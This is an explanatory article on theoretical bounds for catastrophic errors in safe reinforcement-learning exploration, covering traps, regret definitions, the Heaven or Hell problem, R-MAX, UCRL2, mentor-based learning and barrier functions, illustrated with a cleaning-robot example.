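# Bounds on catastrophic errors during learning and what they guarantee for safe exploration

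## What counts as a catastrophic error, and why every bound needs an assumption

Safe exploration is the branch of machine learning theory that deals with learning by trial and error when some errors are permanent. A learner that knows nothing about its surroundings has to try actions to find out what they do, and one of those actions may wreck it or injure someone. Researchers prove theorems, called bounds, that cap the number of such errors or the chance of making one. The definition of an error and the assumptions about the world differ a great deal from one bound to another.

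The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. The standard model of its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The horizon, T, is the number of steps that count towards the agent's score.

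For example, a cleaning robot might work on an upstairs landing that ends in a staircase, with no map. Its state is its position, its actions are to roll one tile in any direction or stay put, and it earns one point for each time step it spends cleaning. In some set-ups, the robot works in episodes of fixed length, and a reset returns it to its starting tile after each one. In others, it gets a single long run.

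Regret is the reward a reference policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collected while learning. The reference is usually the best possible policy, but it can be a competent human's. If the reference policy cleans on all 1,000 steps and the learner cleans on 940, the learner's regret is 60.

### Recoverable errors and traps

Suppose the robot loses 20 steps finding its bearings each time it collides with a table. After three collisions it has lost 60 points, whether the horizon is 1,000 steps or 10,000. If it falls down the stairs at step 100 and can no longer clean, it loses 900 points over the short horizon and 9,900 over the long one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses this difference to define a trap as a state which, once reached, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to the horizon.

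Kosoy also bounds the loss from errors that are not fatal. The paper weights a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, with γ slightly below 1, so 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon. On a scale where the best possible total is 1, a nonfatal error loses at most about (1 − γ)t, where t measures how sharply the value of a state changes with γ. As γ approaches 1 and the agent looks further ahead, this loss approaches zero, but the loss from a trap does not.

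A catastrophe here means an error that no later behaviour can repair. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. A severe error that can be repaired does not count. Whether an error can be repaired also depends on the environment. A robot that falls down the stairs loses at most a day if a caretaker carries it back up every evening.

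Some definitions of regret hide catastrophes because they measure only how well the agent does from whatever state it has reached. A robot at the bottom of the stairs then scores perfectly, because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy points out that some episodic definitions have this effect, and that algorithms built for low regret of this kind over broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Plaut and colleagues instead run the agent and the reference policy from the same start, each on its own sequence of states, so an agent that ruins itself on the first step can have a regret of T − 1.

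Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents whose performance converges to the best still available to them in any computable environment. They assumed that the true environment offers no way to keep getting near-maximal reward forever, and proved that, with probability 1, any given event either happens to such an agent or passes permanently out of its reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the power to do so, which the paper calls incapacitation. Meeting this standard of optimality therefore does not protect an agent from catastrophe.

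### What the theorems count

The simplest measure is the number of harmful events, such as falls. Another is exposure, the number of times the learner takes an unsafe action, whether or not harm follows. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) calls an action unsafe if its probability of causing damage exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose a worn tile tips a robot over 5% of the time, which is above the threshold, and the robot crosses it 40 times, with someone righting it after each fall. The exposure is 40 and the expected number of falls is 2. The chance of no falls is 13% (0.95⁴⁰), so a run without falls is weak evidence of low exposure.

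Constraint violation measures how far the agent oversteps a limit. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of some safety signal within a threshold. Suppose the limit is 10 units of wall contact per episode, and a robot alternates between a policy that averages 12 and one that averages 8. Over 1,000 episodes, the overshoots and undershoots cancel to zero, but the overshoots alone total 1,000. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) calls the sum with cancellation weak regret and the sum without it strong regret. An agent can therefore have zero weak regret while being unsafe in every second episode. This is a problem in practice because a widely used family of algorithms oscillates around the limit in this way.

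Strong bounds have since become much tighter. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm whose total violation, without cancellation, grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes once that number is large enough. In exchange, its reward shortfall may grow as T^(5/6), where T here is the number of episodes. Over a million episodes, that is about 100,000 before constants. A small total violation can still come from many slight violations or one severe one. And because the limit applies to an expectation, a policy that obeys a limit of 0.01 falls per episode may still let the robot fall down the stairs in one episode out of a hundred.

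For permanent harm the natural quantity is the chance of any catastrophe during the run. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the payoff at each step be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through the whole run. A risk of one in a million per step sounds negligible, but over a million steps the chance of catastrophe is

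1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

To keep the chance of a catastrophe during the run to 1%, the risk per step has to be about one in a hundred million. The agent never observes these probabilities, only whether a catastrophe has happened, and once one has, the information is no use.

The strictest target is zero violation with high probability, meaning that the agent never crosses the limit during the whole run, except with a failure probability δ that the designer chooses. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) presents an algorithm that aims for this by running a policy the designer already knows to be safe until the data show that other policies are safe too.

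With δ at 1%, a manufacturer that ships 1,000 robots should allow for about 10 failed runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 1,000 succeed is about 0.004%. Reducing the chance of any failure in the fleet to 1% requires a δ of about 0.001%. A δ this small is often practical, because many bounds depend on δ only through a logarithm. For instance, Castellano and colleagues' bound on the time needed to find every unsafe action contains the factor 1 + ln(1/δ), which rises from 5.6 to 12.5 when δ falls from 1% to 0.001%. However, a high-probability guarantee does not limit the damage in the runs that fail.

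### Sublinear and subconstant regret

The usual goal in learning theory is sublinear regret, meaning that the average loss per step tends to zero as the horizon grows. This is a sensible goal when every error is small and recoverable. But regret that grows as the square root of the number of steps allows 1,000 errors with a loss of 1 each over a million steps, for an average loss of only 0.001. The average can be this low even if one of those errors is catastrophic, such as a fall down the stairs.

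Subconstant regret is the stronger requirement that the total loss tend to zero as T grows. The table compares a total that grows as √T with an illustrative subconstant total that shrinks as T^(−1/4).

| Horizon T | Sublinear total, √T | Average per step | Subconstant total, T^(−1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

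The last column compares runs of different planned lengths. Within any one run, losses only accumulate, so the total can still rise from step to step. The designer sets the algorithm's parameters according to T, so a robot built for a hundred million steps is more careful from its first step than one built for ten thousand.

For this to work, the risk per step has to fall faster than 1/T. If the risk is c/T at every step, the chance of catastrophe over the run approaches 1 − e^(−c) as T grows. The 63% above is the case c = 1.

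Subconstant regret is also relative to the reference policy. If the reference is a human adviser who has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, a learner with negligible regret may run nearly the same risk. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore argue that high-stakes applications need an adviser who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such adviser exists.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

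No algorithm can achieve any of this in an arbitrary environment. Marcus Hutter gave the standard example in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent first chooses between two actions. One leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0, whatever the agent does afterwards.

Suppose the robot faces two identical doors, one leading to a hall full of dust and the other to the stairwell. Let p be the probability that the robot opens the left door first.

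1. If the hall is on the left, the learner succeeds with probability p.
2. If the hall is on the right, it succeeds with probability 1 − p.
3. These two numbers add up to 1, so the smaller of them is at most 1/2.

The learner cannot know which of the two buildings it is in, so no learner can guarantee better than an even chance of picking the right door. Tossing a fair coin achieves this, while a learner that always picks the same door always fails in one of the buildings. If the first step gives no reward and the hall gives one point per step after that, then in at least one building the expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2, which is linear in T.

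The proof holds however much intelligence, memory or computing power the learner has, because all the evidence arrives after the only decision that matters. Hutter suggested counting the mistake as one wrong decision rather than as T lost rewards, since it is hard to blame an agent for lacking information it could not have obtained. That is a fair way to grade a learner, but it does not prevent the robot from falling down the stairs.

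Reluctance to explore does not help either. In Kosoy's version, one action earns a point each time and the other leads to a trap, and in a second environment the actions swap roles. An agent that wants to stick with the safe action cannot tell which one it is. If the robot can also wait outside the doors for no reward, it can avoid the stairwell with certainty, but only by giving up the hall. Its regret is then T − 1 against a policy that knows the right door, so low regret is still impossible.

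### Assumptions that escape the problem

Every positive result has to rule out the two-door situation, most commonly by assuming that the agent can recover from mistakes. In an ergodic MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. Resets have a similar effect. If the robot gets 100 episodes of 100 steps each and opens the wrong door in the first episode, it loses 99 points out of a possible 9,900 and then knows which door to avoid. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) notes that in bandit problems, where actions have no lasting effect on the environment, a limit on the size of any single loss is enough.

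Other bounds assume prior knowledge. The designer may tell the agent exactly which actions are dangerous, so it has nothing to learn about safety. A weaker assumption is that the designer supplies a safe seed (a set of actions or states initially known to be safe) or a complete safe policy. A safe policy is most useful when it comes with safety slack, a known margin below the limit. The agent can then follow the policy most of the time and take occasional risks whose expected harm fits within the margin. Liaw and Plaut observe that such methods generally also need each violation to be bounded, and that their guarantees typically worsen as the slack shrinks. Because the slack only keeps an average within bounds, a single risky action can still be fatal.

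Smoothness lets the agent learn about a place without going there. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a quantity can change as its input changes. If the floor under a robot is 10 degrees short of the tilt that would topple it, and the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per tile, the robot can treat every tile within two tiles as safe. Smoothness alone would not identify a safe first action, so the agent also needs a safe place to start from or someone to ask.

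The robot can get outside help from a mentor, an adviser who, when asked, shows the action they would take in the current state. The robot can then learn which door is right without opening the wrong one. Algorithms of this kind query the mentor when a situation is unfamiliar and are designed to do so less and less often.

The remaining assumption is that the agent can always decline to act. In Liaw and Plaut's model, abstaining gives zero reward, while acting gives a reward of at most 1 that can be arbitrarily negative. An agent that abstains also doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. By averaging over two possible worlds, much as one can with the two doors, Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm achieves sublinear regret if every input is far from any familiar one, at a distance that grows with the horizon. Their positive result therefore also assumes smoothness and one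 familiar input where acting is known to give a positive reward.

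## Mistake bounds that assume the agent can recover

The simplest bounds limit the number of errors a learner makes. Suppose a robot has to predict whether each floor tile ahead is slippery, and a supervisor reveals the answer after each prediction. The robot starts with a list of N candidate rules, one of which is always right. The halving algorithm predicts whatever the majority of the remaining rules predict, then deletes every rule that got the answer wrong.

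Whenever the robot makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, so the list shrinks to half its length or less. After M mistakes it holds at most N/2^M rules. The correct rule never leaves the list, so N/2^M is at least 1, and therefore

M ≤ log₂ N.

With a million rules, log₂ N is 19.9, so the robot makes at most 19 mistakes, however many tiles it meets. With a trillion rules, the limit rises only to 39.

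The bound does not restrict when the mistakes happen or how much damage each one does. It also assumes that the robot receives the right answer after every prediction and then moves on to the next tile. If a wrong prediction sends the robot down the stairs, the robot cannot continue after its first mistake, even though the bound allows 19.

### Counting poor decisions

In reinforcement learning nobody reveals the right action. The agent sees only the result of the action it took, and that action also affects which state it faces next. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, therefore counted poor decisions instead of wrong predictions. Let V*(s) be the largest expected discounted reward available from state s. Let V^A be the discounted reward that the algorithm A will itself collect on average from now on, including the cost of any exploring it has yet to do.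 The sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps at which

V^A(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε,

where s_t is the current state and ε is the shortfall the designer will tolerate. The agent gets one unbroken run without resets. Kakade proved that the number of poor steps has a limit that does not depend on how long the run lasts.

The proof used a modified version of R-MAX, an algorithm from Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*. R-MAX assumes that anything unfamiliar is as good as it could possibly be. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, analysed a version for rewards between 0 and 1 that works as follows:

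1. The agent marks every pair of a state and an action as unknown and gives it the highest value that any behaviour could have, 1/(1 − γ).
2. It computes the best plan according to these values and follows it.
3. Each time it takes an unknown action, it records the reward and the next state.
4. Once it has tried an action m times in a state, it marks the pair as known, replaces the optimistic value with one calculated from its records, and computes a new plan.

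The agent never chooses between exploring and earning reward. It always follows the plan that looks best, and unknown actions look very good. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of poor steps is at most of the order of

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶),

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, including the dependence on δ.

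The proof depends on the chance that the agent will try an unknown action within a planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If that chance is below ε(1 − γ)/2, the agent is mostly taking actions it has already measured, so its plan works about as well as it predicts. Because the prediction is optimistic, the plan must be close to the true optimum. If the chance is higher, the step may be poor, but it is also reasonably likely to lead to an unknown action. Each time the agent tries one, it uses up one of the S × A × m tries it can make before it knows everything, so the number of poor steps is limited too. Accurate records require an m of about S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), and combining these quantities gives the formula.

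For a floor of 100 tiles with five actions, a γ of 0.99 and an ε equal to a tenth of the maximum value, the formula gives 5 × 10¹³ poor steps. A robot making ten moves a second would need about 160,000 years to take that many. This is a worst case, and Strehl and colleagues note that such bounds can be too conservative for MDPs found in practice.

The bound holds even in an environment full of traps, where the agent can't undo its errors, because V*(s_t) is the best value available from the agent's current state. The recovery assumption is in the definition of a mistake, since the number of mistakes is a sensible measure of harm only if the agent can get back to the good states.

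Brafman and Tennenholtz described a state in which every action but one leads somewhere with a very low value, and wrote that a learner without prior knowledge could not be expected to guess the right one. They therefore defined a policy's value as its long-run average reward from the worst starting state. If a building contains a trap with zero reward, every policy has a value of zero, so any learner meets the standard. They thought their results were mainly interesting where every state remains reachable from every other.

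### The diameter of an environment

Another line of work keeps the stricter comparison with a policy that was optimal from the start, and makes the recovery assumption explicit. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the diameter, D, which is the longest average time the agent needs to get from any state to any other when it follows the fastest policy for that pair. An MDP with a finite diameter is communicating, which means the agent can get from any state to any other if it chooses its actions well. On an open floor of 10 by 10 tiles, opposite corners are 18 moves apart, so D is 18.

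Their algorithm, UCRL2, is also optimistic. It keeps a set of all the MDPs that are statistically compatible with its observations, picks the one that offers the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for it. When it has doubled its experience of some action in some state, it updates the set and chooses again. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

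Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below 0.015 · √(DSAT) across all MDPs of a given size and diameter, provided T is large enough. The bound depends on the diameter D because an exploratory action can land the agent in a bad part of the environment, from which it may need up to D steps to return. Each error therefore adds at most about D to the regret, which is small enough for the algorithm to try everything.

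On the 100-tile floor with δ at 1%, the upper bound becomes informative, meaning it falls below T, only after about 600 billion steps. If the floor also has a staircase, and a caretaker carries a fallen robot back up with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step, the average wait is 10,000 steps, so D is at least 10,000. The number of steps before the bound becomes informative grows with the square of D, so it rises more than 300,000-fold. The environment still counts as communicating, but a fallen robot with a working life of 5,000 steps would probably never get back up.

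Without the caretaker, no policy leads from the bottom of the stairs to the landing, so the diameter and the upper bound on regret are both infinite. The bound is still true but gives no information, because regret cannot exceed T anyway when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Newer algorithms have much better bounds under similar assumptions. The bound for *UCRL2* grows with the diameter D, whereas later work replaces D with the span, the largest difference that the choice of starting state makes to the total reward. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) combines the best possible rate with a far shorter burn-in, the number of steps before an algorithm reaches that rate. For 100 states, five actions and a span of 10, the burn-in falls from about 10¹⁰⁴ steps for the previous efficient algorithm to about 500 million, ignoring constants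 and logarithms. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an algorithm whose regret grows only as the logarithm of T, with the best possible leading constant for every communicating MDP. These algorithms learn much faster, but they do not help an agent that has fallen into a trap.

### R-MAX in a building with a trap

Suppose a robot works in a building with a hall, a landing and the bottom of a staircase. In the hall it can clean, which earns 0.8 and leaves it where it is, or roll out to the landing for no reward. On the landing it can roll back to the hall or roll ahead and fall down the stairs, and neither earns a reward. At the bottom, both of its actions earn nothing and leave it there. The robot starts in the hall with a discount factor γ of 0.9, so cleaning forever is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. R-MAX gives every unknown action a value of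 10. Each action always has the same result, so a single try is enough to know it.

Suppose the robot cleans first. It now values cleaning at 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8 and rolling out at 10, so it rolls out to the landing. It knows neither action there. Suppose it rolls ahead and falls. Turning back would only have delayed the fall, because once in the hall the robot would have valued another trip to the landing at 9 and cleaning at 8.9, so it would have returned and rolled ahead.

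| Step | Place | Action | Value of the robot's behaviour from here | Best value from here | Mistake (ε = 1)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall | Clean | 0.8 | 8 | Yes |
| 2 | Hall | Roll out | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | Landing | Roll ahead | 0 | 7.2 | Yes |
| 4 onwards | Bottom | Either | 0 | 0 | No |

The robot makes three mistakes in total by Kakade's count, though breaking the ties differently gives between two and five. From step 4 onwards, it matches the best policy still available. But its regret relative to a robot that stays in the hall and cleans for 1,000 steps is 799.2.

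The same thing happens with γ-regret, which Zamir and colleagues also study. At each step it subtracts the reward received from (1 − γ)V*(s_t), again using the agent's current state. In the example, the three steps before the fall contribute 0, 0.8 and 0.72, and every later step contributes zero, so the total is 1.52. Algorithms can achieve sublinear γ-regret without assuming that the MDP is communicating, but only because the comparison starts from the agent's current state, even if earlier errors led there. Plaut and colleagues call this "defining regret relative to prior errors".

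### Why curiosity destroys or incapacitates the agent

Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem implying that even agents more sophisticated than R-MAX cannot be relied on to notice danger before trying it, if they are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including environments whose rules change over time. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the agent's value and the best value still available to tend to zero with probability 1, while weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of the average gap.

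The theorem depends on a precise definition of "within reach". An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation recurs forever and a fixed computable plan of k steps, started in that situation, causes the event with at least a fixed probability p > 0. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. An agent is incapacitated once its own destruction becomes inaccessible. The paper deliberately leaves "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes and receives.

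The theorem's assumption about the true environment, which the paper names No Heaven, is formally that the agent's value does not approach the maximum of 1. The argument for the strong version then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan in a recurring situation n times and never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the next try, after which every reward is maximal forever. This environment is computable, so the agent has to become optimal in it too.
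3. The agent never makes that next try, so it has the same experience in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second one it could have had a value of 1 each time the situation recurred, but its actual value stays below 1 by a gap that does not close. This contradicts asymptotic optimality.
4. The agent therefore tries every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of these plans destroys it with probability at least p each time, its chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero.

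If the chance p of catastrophe on each try is 1%, the chance of surviving 500 tries is about 0.7%. The theorem for weakly optimal agents has nearly the same proof, but it applies only to situations that recur with a positive long-run frequency.

The environment imagined in step 2 is far-fetched, so that step is the natural one to object to. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he sensibly never tested it. An agent can also leave such possibilities untested if it gives up the guarantee of optimality in every environment.

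Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability. Its first action always gives a reward of 0.5. Its second gives nothing at first but may start giving 1 at some unknown step, and the agent initially puts a 50% chance on this never happening. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once early on and then taking whichever action looks better is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the second action still gives nothing when tried at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure it never will, and trying again is no longer worth the lost reward. The agent then stops exploring and may never get the higher reward. Whether it stops before doing something fatal depends on its prior beliefs.

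The theorem also gives no timescale, so destruction might come long after people have stopped using the agent. And "incapacitated" covers some harmless outcomes. If someone installs a stair gate, the robot can no longer fall down the stairs, which the definition counts as a lost capacity. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word does not suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself, but argue that an advanced agent acting in the real world would have to lose much of its power to become unable to destroy itself. Their remedy is to let a mentor do the exploring.

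### Environments that are not communicating

Some work on non-communicating MDPs deals with states the agent cannot reach, rather than states it cannot leave. For example, a designer may include physically impossible combinations of position and speed in the state space. UCRL2 gives these states a high value because it has never visited them, so it keeps trying to reach them and can suffer linear regret. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) fixes this with an algorithm called TUCRL. Once TUCRL has tried an action often enough without reaching an unvisited state, it provisionally treats that transition as impossible. Its regret bound depends only on the diameter of the part the agent can reach. But the bound assumes the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which rules out traps.

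Many newer bounds, including the average-reward results of Zamir and colleagues, assume a weakly communicating MDP. Such an MDP has a core in which the agent can get from any state to any other, plus some states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. This assumption allows for a one-way entrance to the building but not for the hall and the stairs, because the robot can either stay in the hall forever or leave it for a place with no way back.

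The general case is a multichain MDP, in which different policies can settle permanently in different regions, some better than others. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) presents methods for learning optimal policies in finite multichain MDPs. The methods require the transition graph in advance, which gives the states each action can lead to from each state. In the three-place building, the graph would show that rolling ahead from the landing is irreversible, but not whether the bottom of the stairs is a good place to be, because the graph contains no rewards. An agent facing the two doors of the Heaven or Hell problem would know that both transitions are one-way but have no basis for choosing between them.

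Plaut and colleagues proved a sublinear regret bound for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states and without a transition graph. Their agent asks a mentor so that it doesn't have to test irreversible actions itself.

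## Finding unsafe actions by suffering a finite number of failures

An agent with nobody to ask can still find out which actions are unsafe by taking them. Castellano and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the agent finds every unsafe action after a finite expected number of trials and takes none of them again, which limits its total exposure to unsafe actions. Co-author Juan Bazerque described the result as "guaranteed safety without an infinite number of explorations" in a University of Pittsburgh announcement (2023). The guarantee of safety covers only the agent's behaviour after it has finished learning, because it learns by taking actions that cause harm.

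### Dropping an action at its first harm

The simplest case is a bandit problem with K actions, in which no trial affects later ones. Action a causes harm with an unknown probability μ_a, and after each trial a damage signal is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 otherwise. With zero tolerance, any action with μ_a above 0 is unsafe. The algorithm keeps a list of candidate actions, picks one, and deletes it if harm follows. It never deletes a safe action, because a safe action never causes harm.

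The bound on exposure takes three steps:

1. An unsafe action stays on the list until it first causes harm. The chance that this happens on exactly its nth trial is (1 − μ_a)ⁿ⁻¹μ_a.
2. The average of n under this distribution is 1/μ_a.
3. Adding up the M unsafe actions gives an expected exposure of at most Σ 1/μ_a.

The number of harmful events is at most M, because the agent removes each unsafe action from its list after it causes one such event. This bound holds at every point in the run, however the agent chooses among the remaining actions.

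Suppose a cleaning robot has ten fluids to choose from, and three of them stain the floor in 10%, 5% and 1% of trials. If the robot stops using a fluid after its first stain, it stains the floor at most three times, and the expected number of trials with these three fluids is at most 10 + 20 + 100 = 130. The 1% fluid accounts for most of these trials because its harm is the hardest to detect.

Finding all three takes longer, since the robot spends most of its time on safe fluids. Suppose it picks uniformly from its list and every unsafe action causes harm with probability at least μ_low. After i deletions, K − i actions remain and M − i of them are unsafe, so the next trial causes harm with probability at least μ_low(M − i)/(K − i). The expected time is therefore at most

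(1/μ_low) × [K/M + (K − 1)/(M − 1) + … + (K − M + 1)/1].

For the ten fluids this is 100 × (10/3 + 9/2 + 8) ≈ 1,583 rounds. Castellano and colleagues simplify the sum to M + (K − M)log(M + 1), which gives about 1,270 rounds, but they apply a standard inequality in the wrong direction. If all three fluids stained 1% of the time, the expected time would be exactly 1,583 rounds. With the rates in the example, it is about 857.

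The robot can't tell when it has found every unsafe fluid. A fluid that stains 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a stain. If the designer knows that every unsafe fluid stains at least 1% of the time, the robot can stop after about 9,250 rounds with 99% confidence that it has found them all, however many of the ten are unsafe. Without a known minimum, no number of clean trials is enough for that confidence.

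### Tolerating a small rate of harm

If every fluid stains occasionally, zero tolerance leaves the robot with nothing to use. The designer may instead accept a harm rate of up to μ, in which case a single stain is only weak evidence that a fluid is unsafe. The algorithm then applies Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test to each action. After every trial, it compares the likelihood of the action's record under a harm rate of μ with its likelihood under a rate of μ − ε, where the slack ε is a margin the designer chooses. It deletes the action once the record is at least 1/α times as likely under μ as under μ − ε.

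With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, each stain raises the logarithm of the ratio by 0.69 and each clean trial lowers it by 0.054, so one stain outweighs about 12 clean trials. The threshold is log 20, or about 3, so five stains in a row are enough to delete a fluid.

The test rarely deletes an action whose harm rate is 5% or less. Every record that leads to deletion is at least 20 times as likely at a harm rate of 10% as at 5%. The total probability of these records is at most 1 at 10%, so it is at most 1/20 at 5%. The designer can therefore set α to the largest acceptable chance of ever deleting such an action.

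For an unsafe action, the logarithm rises on average by at least kl(μ, μ − ε) per trial. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish two probabilities:

kl(μ, μ − ε) = μ log(μ/(μ − ε)) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − μ + ε)).

Dividing the threshold by this rate of increase gives the published bound on expected exposure,

M(1 + log(1/α)/kl(μ, μ − ε)).

In the example kl is 0.0207, so the bound is about 146 trials per unsafe action. This is slightly too low because the proof treats the final trial as an average one, but the test can only stop on a harmful trial, which may push the ratio well past the threshold. Allowing for the largest possible overshoot raises the bound to 179. The number of harmful events also goes up. A fluid that stains just over 10% of the time causes between 14 and 18 stains on average before the robot deletes it, compared with one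 under zero tolerance.

A larger ε or α speeds up detection but makes the test delete more safe actions. If the designer cuts ε to 0.01, a fluid just over the limit takes more than 5,000 trials to detect. With ε at 0.05, the theorem doesn't guarantee that fluids with rates between 5% and 10% will be kept. A fluid that stains 8% of the time is within the designer's limit, but the logarithm of its ratio drifts upwards, so the test is certain to delete it eventually. When Castellano and colleagues simulated 1,000 actions with harm rates spread evenly between 0 and 20%, raising α reduced both exposure and the share of safe actions that were kept.

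### Harm that shows up later

In an MDP, harm may follow several steps after the decision that made it unavoidable. Suppose a robot can roll from a landing onto a two-tile ramp that is too steep to stop on. Once on the ramp, it slides from the upper tile to the lower one and then falls off the end, even if it brakes or steers. The mistake was leaving the landing, but the damage signal arrives two steps later.

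The barrier function B*(s, a) records whether it is still possible to avoid harm after taking action a in state s. It is 0 if some policy can then avoid damage forever, and −∞ if none can. The learner starts with zeros everywhere. When it takes action a in state s, arrives in s′ and receives the damage signal d, it makes the update

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term log(1 − d) is 0 without damage and −∞ with it. The last term is −∞ only when the learner has already ruled out every action in s′. It therefore rules out an action that either caused damage or led to a state with no safe action left.

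On the lower tile, the robot falls once after braking and once after steering, and rules out both actions. When it next tries an action on the upper tile, it sees that the action leads to the lower tile and rules it out without another fall. It then rules out leaving the landing in the same way. The learner finds all five unsafe pairs of a state and an action with two falls. In general, each unsafe pair causes at most one harmful event before the learner rules it out.

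*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) introduced the barrier function and showed that it separates safety from reward. If the designer assigns a value of −∞ to any policy that has any chance of causing damage, each policy's value equals its ordinary expected reward plus its barrier function, so the agent can learn the two separately. A robot with a new task can keep its old barrier and run a standard reward-learning algorithm on the actions the barrier allows.

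The expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair is at most

(L + 1) × |S||A|/ρ × log(|S||A| + 1),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of any outcome. L here is the delay before harm shows, which is 2 for the ramp. The proof analyses a slower learner that deals first with the states where damage is immediate, then with the states that lead to those, and so on. Each stage is a bandit problem in which an unsafe action reveals itself with probability at least ρ, so the zero-tolerance bound applies to each of the L + 1 stages. The logarithm inherits the reversed inequality, and replacing it with 1 + log(|S||A|) makes the bound correct.

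For 100 tiles, five actions, a ρ of 0.05 and an L of 2, the corrected bound is about 216,000 samples. Castellano and colleagues also use this figure to bound exposure, since exposure cannot exceed the number of samples. The bound on exposure is loose, and the robot encounters at most 500 harmful events in any case.

Learning what is safe can take much less data than learning what is best, because one harmful event proves that an action is unsafe, whereas comparing two good actions requires accurate averages. Castellano and colleagues compare their bound with one for finding a near-optimal policy, which has 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) in place of (L + 1)/ρ, where ε is now the acceptable shortfall in value. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1, that factor is a million, compared with 60 for the barrier. But if some danger has a probability of one in a million, the barrier's factor rises to three million and the advantage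 disappears.

For an agent that can take some damage, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) adds the remaining damage budget to the state. A robot that can take three dents starts with a budget of three, and only a fourth dent counts as a failure. The same barrier method then applies to the enlarged set of states.

Castellano and colleagues tested barrier learning on a simulated robot in a walled square with an obstacle in the middle. They divided its position, heading and steering commands into 28,224 state-action pairs and learned the barrier over two million episodes from random starting points. They then gave the robot a goal to reach. With the barrier, it succeeded in all 100 test runs at every stage of training they measured, while a standard learner succeeded in 49 of 100 after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. The robot with the barrier also kept further from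 the obstacle. However, these episode counts exclude the two million spent learning the barrier. The published learning curve shows the number of unsafe states found but not the number of collisions, which may have been in the thousands.

### When the assumptions fail

The theorems assume that the agent survives every harm. In the bandit case, the agent must suffer exactly M harmful events to find every unsafe action, one for each. If one of those actions is fatal, an agent that keeps exploring will eventually take it. Liaw and Plaut describe the fundamental obstacle in safe exploration as learning which actions are catastrophic without trying them, and barrier learning does not attempt this.

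A fleet of robots can survive harms that a single robot cannot. If 1,000 robots share one list of unsafe actions, M accidents are enough to teach all of them, but if each robot learns alone, there may be 1,000 × M accidents. A manufacturer might accept M broken robots, but not M injured people.

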